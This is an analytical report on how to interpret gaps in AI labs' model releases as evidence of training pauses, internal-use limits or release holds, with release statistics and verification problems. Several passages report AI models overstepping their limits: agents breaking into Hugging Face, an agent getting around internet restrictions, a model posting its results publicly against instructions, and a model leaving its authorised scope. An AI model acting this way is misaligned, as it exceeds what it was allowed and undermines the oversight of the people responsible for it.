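# AI release cadence and "going dark" as evidence of a pause

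## What a model release shows, and what can happen without one

Release cadence is how often an AI developer releases new models. A developer goes dark when it stops releasing models or reporting progress, whatever the reason. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic earn most of their money by selling access to their models, and they release new ones every few weeks or months. Competitors, customers and regulators use these releases to track each company's progress.

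A break in a lab's release schedule is much harder to interpret. Suppose a lab that usually ships a model every two months has shipped nothing for four. A rival must decide whether to slow its own work, and a regulator must decide whether the lab is keeping a promise to hold back. The lab may have stopped training stronger models. It may be doing covert work, continuing to develop capabilities while outsiders believe it has stopped or know nothing about the work. Or it may have run into ordinary trouble, and a customer waiting for the next product can't tell which. In 2025, Meta postponed Behemoth, the largest version of its Llama 4 model, from April to June and then to the autumn at the earliest, because it was not improving enough to justify a launch, according to PYMNTS's *Meta Delays ‘Behemoth’ AI Model; Business Impact May Be Muted*.

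### From pretraining to release

The first stage of training a large model is pretraining, a long run in which the model learns to predict enormous quantities of text and other data. The second is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, such as writing a program that passes a set of tests, and earns a reward when it succeeds. Its behaviour gradually changes to earn more reward. Staff test the model's abilities along the way and check for dangerous behaviour. The developer may then use the model inside the company (internal deployment) and finally offer it to customers (release, or external deployment).

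OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides model development and use into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and the company requires a safety review before a model moves from one stage to the next. In practice, the stages can overlap. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's statement that its Mythos model was "widely used internally during the later stages of its development", and OpenAI's account of researchers who used its coding agent, Codex, to debug the training run for new Codex releases.

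When a developer releases a model, customers can try it, researchers can run benchmarks on it, and the developer usually publishes a system card, which describes the developer's tests and the risks they found. The release proves that the developer had a model at least this strong by that date and had finished the main training some time before, but it does not prove that the developer is training anything now.

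A company can finish a model long before releasing it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) collects the few public examples. OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it to the public. It finished Voice Engine, a speech model, in late 2022 and made it publicly available in early 2024. An Anthropic employee told a journalist that the company had a model as capable as ChatGPT in May 2022, about half a year before ChatGPT came out. These cases are few and old, so they show that a long delay is possible but give little idea of what is typical today.

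The earlier stages leave almost no public trace. When Anthropic announced in November 2026 that it had put off a pretraining run, Tech Trenches' sceptical blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* pointed out that nobody outside the company had seen the original start date or would see the new one. Invited outsiders can see more. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI agreed in November 2026 to let four organisations examine some of the resources its own researchers use, including source code, training data and checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved partway through training. One of the four is METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, which will focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. The public still depends on what such assessors are allowed to publish. Anthropic gave METR internal data for a separate study of its pace of research,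 and Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, conceded in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that heavy redactions made the findings harder for others to check.

Internal deployment is closer to release than pretraining, but outsiders see hardly more of it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) contrasts AI with medicine, where drug companies must submit trial protocols and results to the US regulator before and during testing, so oversight begins while the risks are least understood. Regulators get no comparable signal when a lab gives a new model to its own staff. California's SB 53 does require the largest AI developers to report on the risks of internal use about every three months. The reports go privately to a state emergency office, where a single adviser reviews them, according to Transformer's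 *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*. In Europe, a code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for a description of how a developer uses its model, including to build other models. Charnock and colleagues note that neither the law nor the code specifies what information about internal deployment a developer should disclose or make public. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) explains that it is still an open question whether the EU's AI Act itself covers internal deployment.

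Researchers also disagree about what counts as internal deployment. Stix and colleagues count a model as internally deployed only if it is available exclusively to the organisation that made it. Charnock and colleagues object that this leaves out models that a lab sells but also relies on for its own sensitive work, such as AI research or maintaining its training systems. Under the narrower definition, a model would stop counting as internally deployed on the day it went on sale, even if it was still writing the code for its successor. The wider definition suits an observer better. It includes any use a developer makes of its own model for its own work, whether or not customers can buy it.

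### Stopping one stage and not the others

Restraint means deliberately doing less than one could, and a developer can exercise it in training, internal use or release without changing the others. A training pause stops or postpones the training of more capable models. An internal-use limit bars the developer from using a finished model for its own capabilities research (research aimed at making stronger models). A release hold keeps a finished model from customers, though staff may still use it. These three measures affect release cadence quite differently.

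| Form of restraint | What the developer can still do | Effect on release cadence |
|---|---|---|
| Training pause | Finish, sell and use models it has already trained | Possibly none for months |
| Internal-use limit | Train new models, sell existing ones, and use the restricted model for exempt work such as safety research | None necessarily |
| Release hold | Train the next model and use the withheld one in-house | A gap, unless other models fill it |

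Silence is therefore direct evidence only that a lab is not releasing models. Rivals are likely to care most about a pause in training, but a lab that pauses training may keep releasing models for some time because it still has finished ones to sell. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Anthropic moved pretraining of its next model from November 2026 to January, yet Tech Trenches lists two Anthropic releases, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, on 9 November. An observer who watched only releases would have concluded that nothing had changed.

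A pause can cover only part of training. In August 2026 OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*. A hold like that would not by itself prevent a lab from pretraining another model. A developer can also apply several kinds of restraint at once for different reasons. According to Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*, OpenAI withheld a model named GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 because its behaviour "didn't quite meet the bar", about a week after pausing the training of its most advanced models. Reversing one of those decisions would not have reversed the other.

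Limits on internal use are the hardest to detect. Anthropic has said that for 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research meant to make future models more capable, though it exempts safety, security and alignment work. Customers would notice no difference if the company broke this rule. In 2026, OpenAI went further and withdrew an unreleased model from its staff after the model ignored instructions and posted its benchmark results on the public internet. The company later improved its safeguards and returned the model to internal use. The withdrawal did not affect the release record because nobody outside OpenAI had ever had the model. Transformer estimates that OpenAI disclosed the incident at least ten weeks after it happened.

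The companies' own safety rules also distinguish between deploying a model and developing it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets out the precautions it requires for dangerous capabilities. OpenAI must sufficiently reduce the risks of a model that reaches the "High" threshold before deploying it. If a model reaches the "Critical" threshold during development, OpenAI also requires safeguards on the development work, whether or not it plans to deploy the model. A model that reaches High but not Critical could therefore go unreleased for a long time while work on it continued. OpenAI has begun revising the framework, so the exact rules may change.

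### Why the unreleased model can matter most

Labs now use their models to do AI research, so a model can be valuable to a lab even if it is never released. It can write code for experiments, generate training data and help debug the next training run. The resulting model may be better at these same jobs. AI systems doing the research that produces more capable AI systems is called recursive self-improvement.

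Some writers use the phrase only for the fully autonomous form. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* defines it as a system that designs and develops its own successor with no human intervention. AI companies say they have not reached that point. According to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here*, humans still chose research goals, validated results and oversaw the computing infrastructure in August 2026. OpenAI wrote the following month that the fully autonomous form "is not happening today", as quoted in Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks*.

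After an 11-week study of Anthropic, METR reported in November 2026 that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier. It attributed most of the acceleration to AI, chiefly as an assistant to human researchers, and Anthropic had not released the models responsible. Some of METR's evidence on productivity is weak because it came from informal polls of employees, but the estimate of the overall pace rests on benchmark scores.

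A lab that stops selling its best model gives up revenue but not necessarily speed, and it might work faster if it moved the chips that would have served customers to research. Charnock and colleagues suggest that regulators should learn what share of a lab's computing goes to internally deployed models, partly because a shift towards internal use can be a sign that AI is taking over more of the research. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic announced that it was holding Mythos back from the public, but its staff could use the model, and the company put their average productivity gain at fourfold.

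Stix and colleagues argued in 2025 that companies would come to prefer keeping models in-house to releasing them. AI researchers are a lab's scarcest and most expensive labour, so a model that could replace them or make them more productive might be worth more inside the lab than on the market. Keeping the model private would also stop competitors from using it. Stix and colleagues expected the income from selling access to be small compared with these gains. This was a forecast, and companies have continued to release models since.

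Safety concerns could also lead labs to stop releasing models. Employees of Anthropic and OpenAI were debating in November 2026 whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, because they thought the models too dangerous to release, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic, OpenAI grapple with unreleased AI models, Axios reports*. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. An outsider would also find it very hard to tell whether a lab had withheld a model out of caution or to get ahead.

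In *If it's not safe for the public*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, Brinton suggests that labs should use only publicly released models for their own research and development. The strongest released model would then be the strongest a lab could be using for its research, so outsiders could interpret a lack of new releases with more confidence. Brinton accepts that the rule would not be enough by itself to control the pace of development. It would also need a way to check what runs inside the lab, which outsiders lack, and it would give companies a reason to release models they had doubts about.

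### Selling models and funding them from a budget

How much revenue a developer loses by not releasing models depends on who funds its work. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in Big Technology's *The Making Of Dario Amodei* (2025) that most of the company's revenue came from selling access to its models, largely to other companies that build them into their own products. Anthropic was still unprofitable then. Its annualised revenue rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $30 billion by early April 2026, according to Mint's *How dangerous is Mythos, Anthropic’s new AI model?*, and that money helps to pay for chips and staff. A company in this position needs something to sell, and its customers can leave for a competitor with a better model. Private companies also hold nearly 80 percent of the world's AI computing power, according to Hatheway (2026) in *The White House Wants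 to Vet AI Models*.

The managers of a state AI programme must satisfy the officials who fund it, and they can do that in secret. They may also have good reason to keep what they make to themselves. The American government has long stockpiled undiscovered software flaws, including flaws in American software used abroad, so that it can exploit them when the effect would be greatest. Anthropic's Mythos model was unusually good at finding such flaws, and Anthropic offered it to selected software companies so that they could repair their products, with plans to eventually charge them five times the price of its predecessor. An intelligence agency with the same model would have had an incentive to tell no one. Since a secret programme has no history of releases, four months without one would look no different from the four months before.

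The contrast is one of degree, because investors can fund a company through a long silence. Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026, for example, raised $81 billion. Safe Superintelligence, co-founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, says that it has one goal and one product, a safe superintelligence. Stix and colleagues take this to mean that it will very likely keep every earlier system in-house. Silence is therefore part of that lab's business plan, but it is unusual from a company with thousands of paying customers and needs explaining.

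To explain a lab's silence, an observer can first establish what the lab says it has stopped, then compare the silence with the lab's normal release timing and work out what the lab loses by it. The observer can then estimate how far the lab's unreleased models are ahead of its public ones, and look for evidence that would be likely under a real pause and unlikely under covert work, or the reverse. The same steps apply to a state programme, though much less information is available.

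## First step: establish what the lab says it has stopped

News coverage often blurs which activity a lab has stopped. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026), published in Fortune, said the company was slowing the release of its next model, but its second sentence reported that Anthropic had actually pushed back the model's training by at least six weeks. A reader who saw only the headline would have watched for a gap in Anthropic's releases. Similarly, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) summarized OpenAI's August measures as a pause in frontier training, when the company had halted one type of reinforcement learning and postponed one large run.

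An observer can avoid this confusion by putting the same five questions to every announcement:

1. Which stage does the restraint cover: training, internal use or release?
2. What can the lab still do?
3. When did the restraint begin, and when does it end?
4. Who decides that it has ended?
5. Who outside the lab could check the dates?

The stage of development the lab says it has stopped determines where an observer should look, since only a release hold is likely to show up quickly in the release record. Exemptions matter because they can let a lab keep its promise while giving up very little. If no outsider can check the dates, nobody will catch a lab that breaks its promise.

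### OpenAI's pauses, August to November

Four restraints at OpenAI became public between 18 August and 28 September 2026. They began after a swarm of the company's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, during a test in July.

OpenAI said on 18 August that it had paused "deployment-focused" reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. The term suggests training that prepares a model for customers. The company also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold and restarted it on 28 August, as it reported the next month in *Path to Astra*. These announcements show fairly well which stage of training stopped and for how long. But outsiders learned of the two-week halt only after it had begun, so they could not have followed it as it happened.

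The September pause was broader, and its limits are less clear. On 20 September an agent in a training run got around OpenAI's internet restrictions and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and paused "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models, as quoted in the Press Trust of India report *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. Inference means running an existing model, and tool use means letting it act through other software, for instance by executing code or browsing the web.

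The phrase "with tool-use" could apply to inference alone or to all three activities. If it applies to all three, OpenAI could have carried on pretraining, which doesn't require the model to use tools. If it applies to inference alone, all training of the most capable models stopped. A rival's estimate of how much time OpenAI gave up would differ greatly between the two readings. The Associated Press headline, "OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models", fits the second reading. So does Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*, which describes OpenAI's 30 November essay, *People must remain in control of the future*. According to Diario TI, Sam Altman, the chief executive, and Greg Brockman, the president, recalled in the essay that they had suspended the training and evaluation of their most capable models, at a real competitive disadvantage.

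It is also unclear when the pause ended. OpenAI said in September that it would resume training once it was confident that it had additional safeguards, according to the Associated Press. Diario TI's account of the November essay gives the month the pause began but no end date. The best evidence is indirect. By 26 November OpenAI had released two new models, Astra 6.2 and Sol 6.2, and published a model card for them, according to thezvi's newsletter *AI #196*. A company would struggle to test a new flagship model properly without letting it use tools, so OpenAI had probably resumed at least that kind of evaluation by then. The releases are weaker evidence that training had resumed, since OpenAI could have trained most of both models before 20 September.

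The fourth restraint was a release hold on one model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI had planned to launch in October. In internal tests, the model did not reliably stay within the scope its users had authorised, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. The hold covered only that model, so OpenAI broke no commitment by selling Astra 6.2 about two months later.

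### Anthropic's measures

Anthropic's main announcement came on 30 November, a few hours before OpenAI's essay. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejected a general pause in AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable", but said Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed safe AI was possible. He described limited steps that the company took voluntarily and that cover all three stages.

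The step that made headlines was a delay in training. Anthropic had decided that its next generation of models needed a higher standard of alignment and security than it could then meet. It moved the start of pretraining from November to January, according to a passage copied to LessWrong in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). The company wanted the time mainly to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, from theft. Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If "a few months" means three, six weeks is half of that gap.

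Amodei acknowledged in his notes that Anthropic is continuing smaller-scale internal research, which will make up for some but by no means all of the delay, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Labs use small experiments to choose the data and settings for a large run. Six more weeks of these experiments could give Anthropic a better plan for the January run, so the company may lose less than six weeks of progress.

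A move from November to January could mean a delay of 32 days (November 30 to January 1) to 91 days (November 1 to January 31), and "at least six weeks" rules out only delays shorter than 42 days. Anthropic will judge for itself whether it has made enough progress by January, and will extend the delay if it is not satisfied. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile commentary on the essay, Anthropic now requires a risk assessment before any more powerful training run, and the Responsible Scaling Officer who signs it off is an Anthropic employee.

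The 14-day rule limits internal use by keeping a new model out of capabilities research for its first two weeks. It applies to each model that "advances the frontier", according to CNA's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*. The rule is meant to stop a new model from immediately working on its own successor. Amodei compared such waiting periods to the control rods that slow a nuclear reaction. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported that Anthropic regards the rule as experimental and may lengthen the wait. Amodei wants Congress to impose a 60-to-90-day wait on models significantly more powerful than their predecessors, and to let a qualified agency extend it.

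Anthropic released Opus 5.5 on 22 September and Fable 5.2 on 9 November, 48 days apart. If those dates roughly track when it finished training the models, a 14-day wait would take up a little over a quarter of the time between them. A 60-day wait would be longer than the whole interval, so a new model could not help build its immediate successor. During the 14-day wait, Anthropic's researchers can still use the previous model, so they lose only the new model's advantage over it.

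The rule also has soft edges:

- **Which models count.** Anthropic decides whether a model advances the frontier, and a model that falls slightly short of the company's best would escape the wait.
- **When the clock starts.** The 14 days follow the end of training. Anthropic's staff widely used Mythos during the later stages of its own development, and a wait that starts after training does not obviously prevent that.
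- **What counts as safety work.** Tech Trenches objects that the company itself draws the line between exempt safety work and capabilities research. The blog's author runs coding agents under written rules, and one of them twice ignored a rule in capital letters. He expects a written rule inside a company to be about as reliable unless some technical barrier enforces it.

The last objection is partly unfair, because a company can discipline employees who break its rules. But even a company acting in good faith would find it hard to separate safety research from capabilities research. For example, work that makes a model follow instructions more reliably makes it both safer and more useful.

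The remaining steps affect release and internal use. Anthropic recently paused the general release of new frontier models and delayed the full internal deployment of one of them, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Freedom Bunker adds that the release hold will last until Anthropic improves its misuse classifiers, the software that detects customers trying to do harm. A hold on "general" release would still let the company offer a model to selected organisations, as it does with Mythos 5.2, and a delay to "full" internal deployment could still let some staff use the model. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November, so the hold must either have begun after that release or cover only stronger models.

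The table sets out how each announcement answers the five questions. "Insiders" are employees and any outside assessors whom the lab has let in.

| Restraint | Stage | What the lab can still do | Start and end | Who decides it is over | Who could check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: deployment-focused reinforcement learning | Training | Other training; selling models | Two weeks in August | OpenAI | Insiders |
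| OpenAI: largest planned reinforcement learning run | Training | Pretraining and other runs; selling models | Held until 28 August | OpenAI | Insiders |
| OpenAI: September pause, most capable models | Training, testing and use | Work on weaker models; possibly training without tools | From about 20 September, with no fixed end | OpenAI | Insiders |
| OpenAI: GPT-6.1 Astra | Release | Release other models | From late September, with no fixed end | OpenAI | Anyone |
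| Anthropic: pretraining of the next model | Training | Small-scale research; work on models it has already pretrained | November to January, or longer | Anthropic | Insiders |
| Anthropic: 14-day rule | Internal use | Safety, security and alignment work; any research with older models | 14 days after training each frontier model | Fixed, but Anthropic decides which models count | Insiders |
| Anthropic: full internal deployment of one model | Internal use | Partial internal use | No dates given | Anthropic | Insiders |
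| Anthropic: new frontier models | Release | Sell existing models; possibly offer new ones to selected organisations | From autumn 2026 until misuse classifiers improve | Anthropic | Anyone |

Members of the public can check only the two release holds. Checking anything else depends on insiders, and outside assessors still have limited access. In November, after its August and September pauses had begun, OpenAI agreed to admit four organisations. Anthropic already has embedded evaluators, but thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that neither lab gives them the full employee-like access it promised. When METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

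### Releases during a training delay

In September, Amodei called for companies to improve their models more slowly (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026). Ten days later, Anthropic launched Opus 5.5, and OpenAI unveiled GPT-6 Sol within minutes. On 9 November, Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, its most powerful models yet. It had originally planned to begin pretraining their successor that month.

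Dianne Penn, who runs product management for research at Anthropic, defended the company's record by telling CNBC, "We called for pacing, not pausing," according to Freedom Bunker. Her distinction is fair up to a point, because Anthropic never promised to stop selling models it had already trained. Tech Trenches makes the same observation as a complaint, writing that whatever earned money that quarter arrived on schedule.

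If Anthropic's training delay causes a gap in releases, the gap will come when the postponed model would otherwise have been ready, probably well into 2027. By then a six-week slip could have many other causes. The hold on general release, by contrast, should produce a visible gap at the top of Anthropic's range fairly soon. Someone who attributed that gap to the pretraining delay would be right that Anthropic was holding back but wrong about what it had stopped.

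### Limits set by capability

Both essays of 30 November proposed basing future limits on how capable a model is, which would avoid some of the problems with dates. Altman and Brockman suggested a series of capability thresholds, with a lab having to show that it had adequate safeguards before crossing each one. The first threshold would test whether people can still see and understand what a model is doing. They proposed measuring capability with perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts the next piece of text, alongside other tests. Amodei favoured a law that would block the training or deployment of models above certain thresholds unless safety had improved to match. A government agency would set the thresholds.

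A perplexity threshold would make it much clearer what a lab had stopped. "We will not train a model that scores better than this" is easier to interpret than "we have delayed our next model". But perplexity measures some stages of training much better than others. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has conceded that it misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, according to Diario TI. Labs develop much of that ability through reinforcement learning after pretraining, so a lab that had reached its perplexity limit could keep making its models more capable. This is why OpenAI wants other tests as well.

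The proposals differ most on who would check compliance. Amodei wants government agencies or licensed third parties to test models, with the power to block them. Altman and Brockman argue that a lab slowing down on its own can't know whether its rivals are doing the same, but they don't say who would verify compliance or what would happen to a lab that broke the rules. Pachocki admits that labs calculate perplexity differently. OpenAI's figures come from internal code, so outsiders can't reproduce them.

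### Is Anthropic's delay real?

Only Anthropic can supply the dates of its delay, so sceptics doubt that it gave anything up. If Anthropic had never planned to begin in November, the public record would look the same.

The most plausible version of this doubt is that the lab has a real training run planned but is presenting an ordinary gap before it as a sacrifice. Labs do not pretrain flagship models continuously. After one run they spend months on reinforcement learning, testing and preparation for the next. In the discussion under StanislavKrym's post, the commenter Archimedes asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some new models and would now spend the time and computing power on the later stages of training them. Anthropic's other announcements are consistent with this, since it was putting off the full internal deployment of a frontier model that autumn and so did have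 a new model to work on. But a delay that came at a convenient time could still be real, even if other work for the chips made it less of a sacrifice.

Anthropic disclosed its decision to delay pretraining by more than a month in its share-offering prospectus, filed on 26 October, before the planned start date. This counts against a harsher theory from one critic on X, that the company missed its schedule and then presented the delay as a matter of principle. Managers can see a delay coming, so the filing doesn't rule the theory out, but it does show that Anthropic did not invent the explanation after missing a November date. Tech Trenches accepts that a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk and concludes that Anthropic did postpone something, though nobody outside the company can say by how much.

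Others suspected that Anthropic was hiding something more alarming than a late project, and Nolan reported rumours among AI insiders that the company had found a way to use AI to defeat encryption. Amodei said the delay was not caused by a safety or security incident, or by any credible concern about one. Anthropic has not confirmed the rumours, and some experts dismissed them as overblown or based on mistaken information. Even if true, they would explain why the company delayed its training run but would not establish that it did.

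Jacob Young, another commenter on LessWrong, gave the simplest reason to believe the announcement. Amodei made the claim so publicly that someone would blow the whistle if Anthropic were using it as cover to race ahead. This is a fairly strong argument against an outright lie. Some of the staff Anthropic has moved to safety and security work came from its pretraining team and would probably know whether a large run had been due in November. Some of its employees have also criticised the company in public. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned over safety, accused both Anthropic and his former employer, OpenAI, of gambling with people's lives.

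The argument is much weaker against the idea of a natural gap. An employee can expose a made-up start date or a secret run that began in December, but a mixed motive is harder to expose. If the run really was due in November, and Anthropic postponed it partly for security and partly because it had other uses for the chips, every date in the announcement would be true and a whistleblower would have little to report.

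The reassignment of staff is better evidence that Anthropic is giving something up. Roger Dearnaley, who also commented on the post, argued that critics who looked only at the six weeks missed the company's other expensive decisions. According to Nolan, dozens of technical staff have already moved to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, most of them from reinforcement learning, pretraining or inference. Anthropic is now moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders, from the teams that build its models. The first group's new assignments are indefinite, so they could outlast the delay. A company that was only waiting for its next run to begin would have little reason to reassign those people.

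The size of the sacrifice is still hard to judge. Nolan gives the number of people moved but not the size of the teams they left, and losing 100 people would matter much more to a team of 300 than to one of 2,000. Some of their new work also serves Anthropic's commercial interests. Better protection for its weights makes it harder for competitors to steal them, and the company needs better misuse classifiers before it can resume general releases. The company says it has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues, but that total doesn't show how serious they were.

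The commenter Afterimage doubted that Amodei would announce a mostly fake pause, because it would ruin Anthropic's reputation for a very minor gain. The exception was the last few months before superintelligence, when a short lead might be worth more to the company than being trusted. On that reasoning, a lab's statements would be least reliable in those months, when its rivals most need to rely on them, so by then the rivals would need a way to check its training runs themselves.

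## Second step: compare the silence with normal timing and rival explanations

Every lab leaves gaps between releases, so an observer needs to know how long a lab's gaps usually are before reading anything into one of them. Past release dates give a first estimate. OpenAI makes a convenient example because it releases often and publishes a dated list. These are its main language models from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra:

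| Model | Release date | Days since the previous release |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | n/a |
| GPT-5 Pro | 6 October 2025 | 60 |
| GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | 66 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 5 February 2026 | 56 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5 March 2026 | 28 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 April 2026 | 49 |
| GPT-5.6 | 9 July 2026 | 77 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | 56 |

The seven intervals total 392 days, an average of 56 days, or eight weeks. They typically differ from that average by about 15 days (the standard deviation). The longest, between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, was 77 days.

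OpenAI's list confirms the last two dates, but press reports confirm only the month for some of the earlier models. The Decoder's *OpenAI kills its dedicated coding model Codex again, folding it into GPT-5.5* puts GPT-5.3 Codex in early February, and Znews' *ChatGPT có nâng cấp lớn*, a Vietnamese report on GPT-5.5, puts GPT-5.2 in December and GPT-5.4 in March. An error of a day or two in these dates would hardly matter, because the average depends only on the first date, the last date and the number of releases. Moving a release in the middle lengthens the interval on one side and shortens the other by the same amount.

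OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra, which it calls its "new frontier model" (*Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026) gives the release date as 17 November, 75 days after GPT-6 Astra. Adding that interval raises the average to 58 days and the standard deviation to 16 days.

### How surprising is a 112-day silence?

Suppose OpenAI released no new flagship for 112 days after GPT-6.2 Astra, through 9 March 2027. That is twice the 56-day average, but whether it should worry anyone depends on how regular OpenAI's releases are.

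At one extreme, releases could come at random, with the same chance of a release on every day. The probability of a silence longer than t days is then

P(silence > t) = exp(−t/56)

where 56 is the average interval. For 112 days this gives exp(−2), or about 14%. Random timing has no memory. A lab that has been silent for 56 days is no closer to its next release than it was on the first day, and the chance of 56 more silent days is still 37%.

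If release timing were random, each interval would have a 14% chance of exceeding 112 days. OpenAI has six or seven intervals a year, and the chance that at least one in six would be that long is 58%. Someone who watched one lab for a year would therefore probably see a silence this long even if nothing unusual had happened, and someone who watched five labs would almost certainly see one.

At the other extreme, releases could be as regular as the table suggests. If the intervals followed a bell curve with an average of 56 days and a standard deviation of 15, then 112 days would lie 3.7 standard deviations above the average, and the chance of such a long gap would be about 0.01%. That figure is too low because the average and standard deviation are estimated from only seven intervals. Student's t-distribution, the usual correction for a small sample, gives about 0.7%, or roughly one chance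 in 150.

So the same silence is either unremarkable or very rare. OpenAI's record counts against purely random timing, which tends to produce some very short gaps. If seven intervals are random, the chance that none is shorter than half their average is one in 64. OpenAI's shortest interval, 28 days, is exactly half the average.

But the record is almost no evidence of how often OpenAI stalls, because it contains no stalls. Suppose a lab has a 10% chance of a months-long delay before each release. It would have a 48% chance of seven normal intervals in a row, like OpenAI's, yet it would still go quiet for months about once every year and a half. An observer who judged the lab only by those seven intervals would treat each stall as nearly impossible and look for a dramatic cause.

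*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports a company spokesperson's statement that OpenAI has adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases, but gives no new schedule. Normal gaps between OpenAI's releases may therefore be longer in 2027 than they were in 2025 and early 2026.

### Which releases to count

The choice of which models to include in the series can change the answer more than any statistical refinement. GPT-5 Pro is a doubtful entry because OpenAI's highest-paying ChatGPT subscribers had it from August 2025, before the company began selling it to developers in October. The table also leaves out GPT-5.1, which OpenAI released on 12 November 2025. Replacing GPT-5 Pro with GPT-5.1 leaves the average at 56 days but makes the first interval 97 days long. The standard deviation rises from 15 to 25 days, and a 112-day silence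 is then only about two weeks longer than that first interval.

Including smaller models shortens the average interval. Between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 22 September, GPT-6.1 Sol on 29 September and GPT-6.1 Terra on 26 October. With these releases included, the five intervals since 9 July are 56, 19, 7, 27 and 22 days, an average of about 26 days. Relative to their average, these intervals also vary much more than the gaps between the main models.

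| Releases counted | Average interval (days) | Standard deviation (days) | Chance of a 112-day gap if timing is random | Chance if timing is regular |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The eight main releases | 56 | 15 | 14% | 0.7% |
| The same, with GPT-5.1 in place of GPT-5 Pro | 56 | 25 | 14% | 4% |
| The eight main releases plus GPT-6.2 Astra | 58 | 16 | 15% | 0.7% |
| Every new language model since 9 July 2026 | 26 | 18 | 1% | 0.6% |

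An observer should compare a gap with other gaps of the same kind. If OpenAI went 112 days without a new flagship but kept releasing cheaper models, the first three rows would apply, and the gap might be ordinary. If it released no language models at all for 112 days, the last row would apply, and the gap would be rare under either assumption.

A line of models can also end because the company reorganises its products. OpenAI used to sell separate Codex models for programming. According to The Decoder, it merged them into the main model with GPT-5.4, so GPT-5.3 Codex was the last one. Someone who tracked only Codex models would have counted more than nine months of silence by 17 November 2026, although OpenAI kept releasing better programming models during that time.

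### Comparing Anthropic and Google

Anthropic has fewer comparable releases. Its Fable models are the strongest it sells to the general public. Freedom Bunker dates Fable 5 to 9 June 2026. 9to5Mac's *Anthropic upgrades Claude with new Fable 5.1 model, details here* covers Fable 5.1, which came out on 1 September, and TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) dates Fable 5.2 to 9 November. The intervals are 84 and 69 days, an average of about 77. A 112-day silence would therefore be about one and a half times Anthropic's usual gap but twice OpenAI's. Two intervals are too few to estimate how regular the releases are.

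The past release intervals are still enough to show when Anthropic's current release hold could become visible. If the Fable line kept to them, the next version would be due between 17 January and 1 February 2027. Had Anthropic not announced the hold on 30 November, an observer with only the release dates would have had no reason to suspect one for at least another seven weeks, and no strong reason until February or March.

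An earlier hold lasted about as long as the silence in the example. In an October 2026 post reported by Tech Trenches, Amodei said that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from February to June. Anthropic did not announce the hold until April.

Google's releases come in batches. TecAdmin lists Gemini 4 Carbon on 10 November, Gemini 4 Hydrogen on 12 November and Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November. Counting them as three separate releases gives an average interval of four days, which would make an ordinary month without a release look alarming. It makes more sense to count the batch as one release.

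Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all released major models between 9 and 18 November, much as OpenAI and Anthropic had launched models minutes apart in September. Labs probably time some announcements to compete with one another, so a lab's silence is more unusual when its rivals are releasing models than when they are quiet too.

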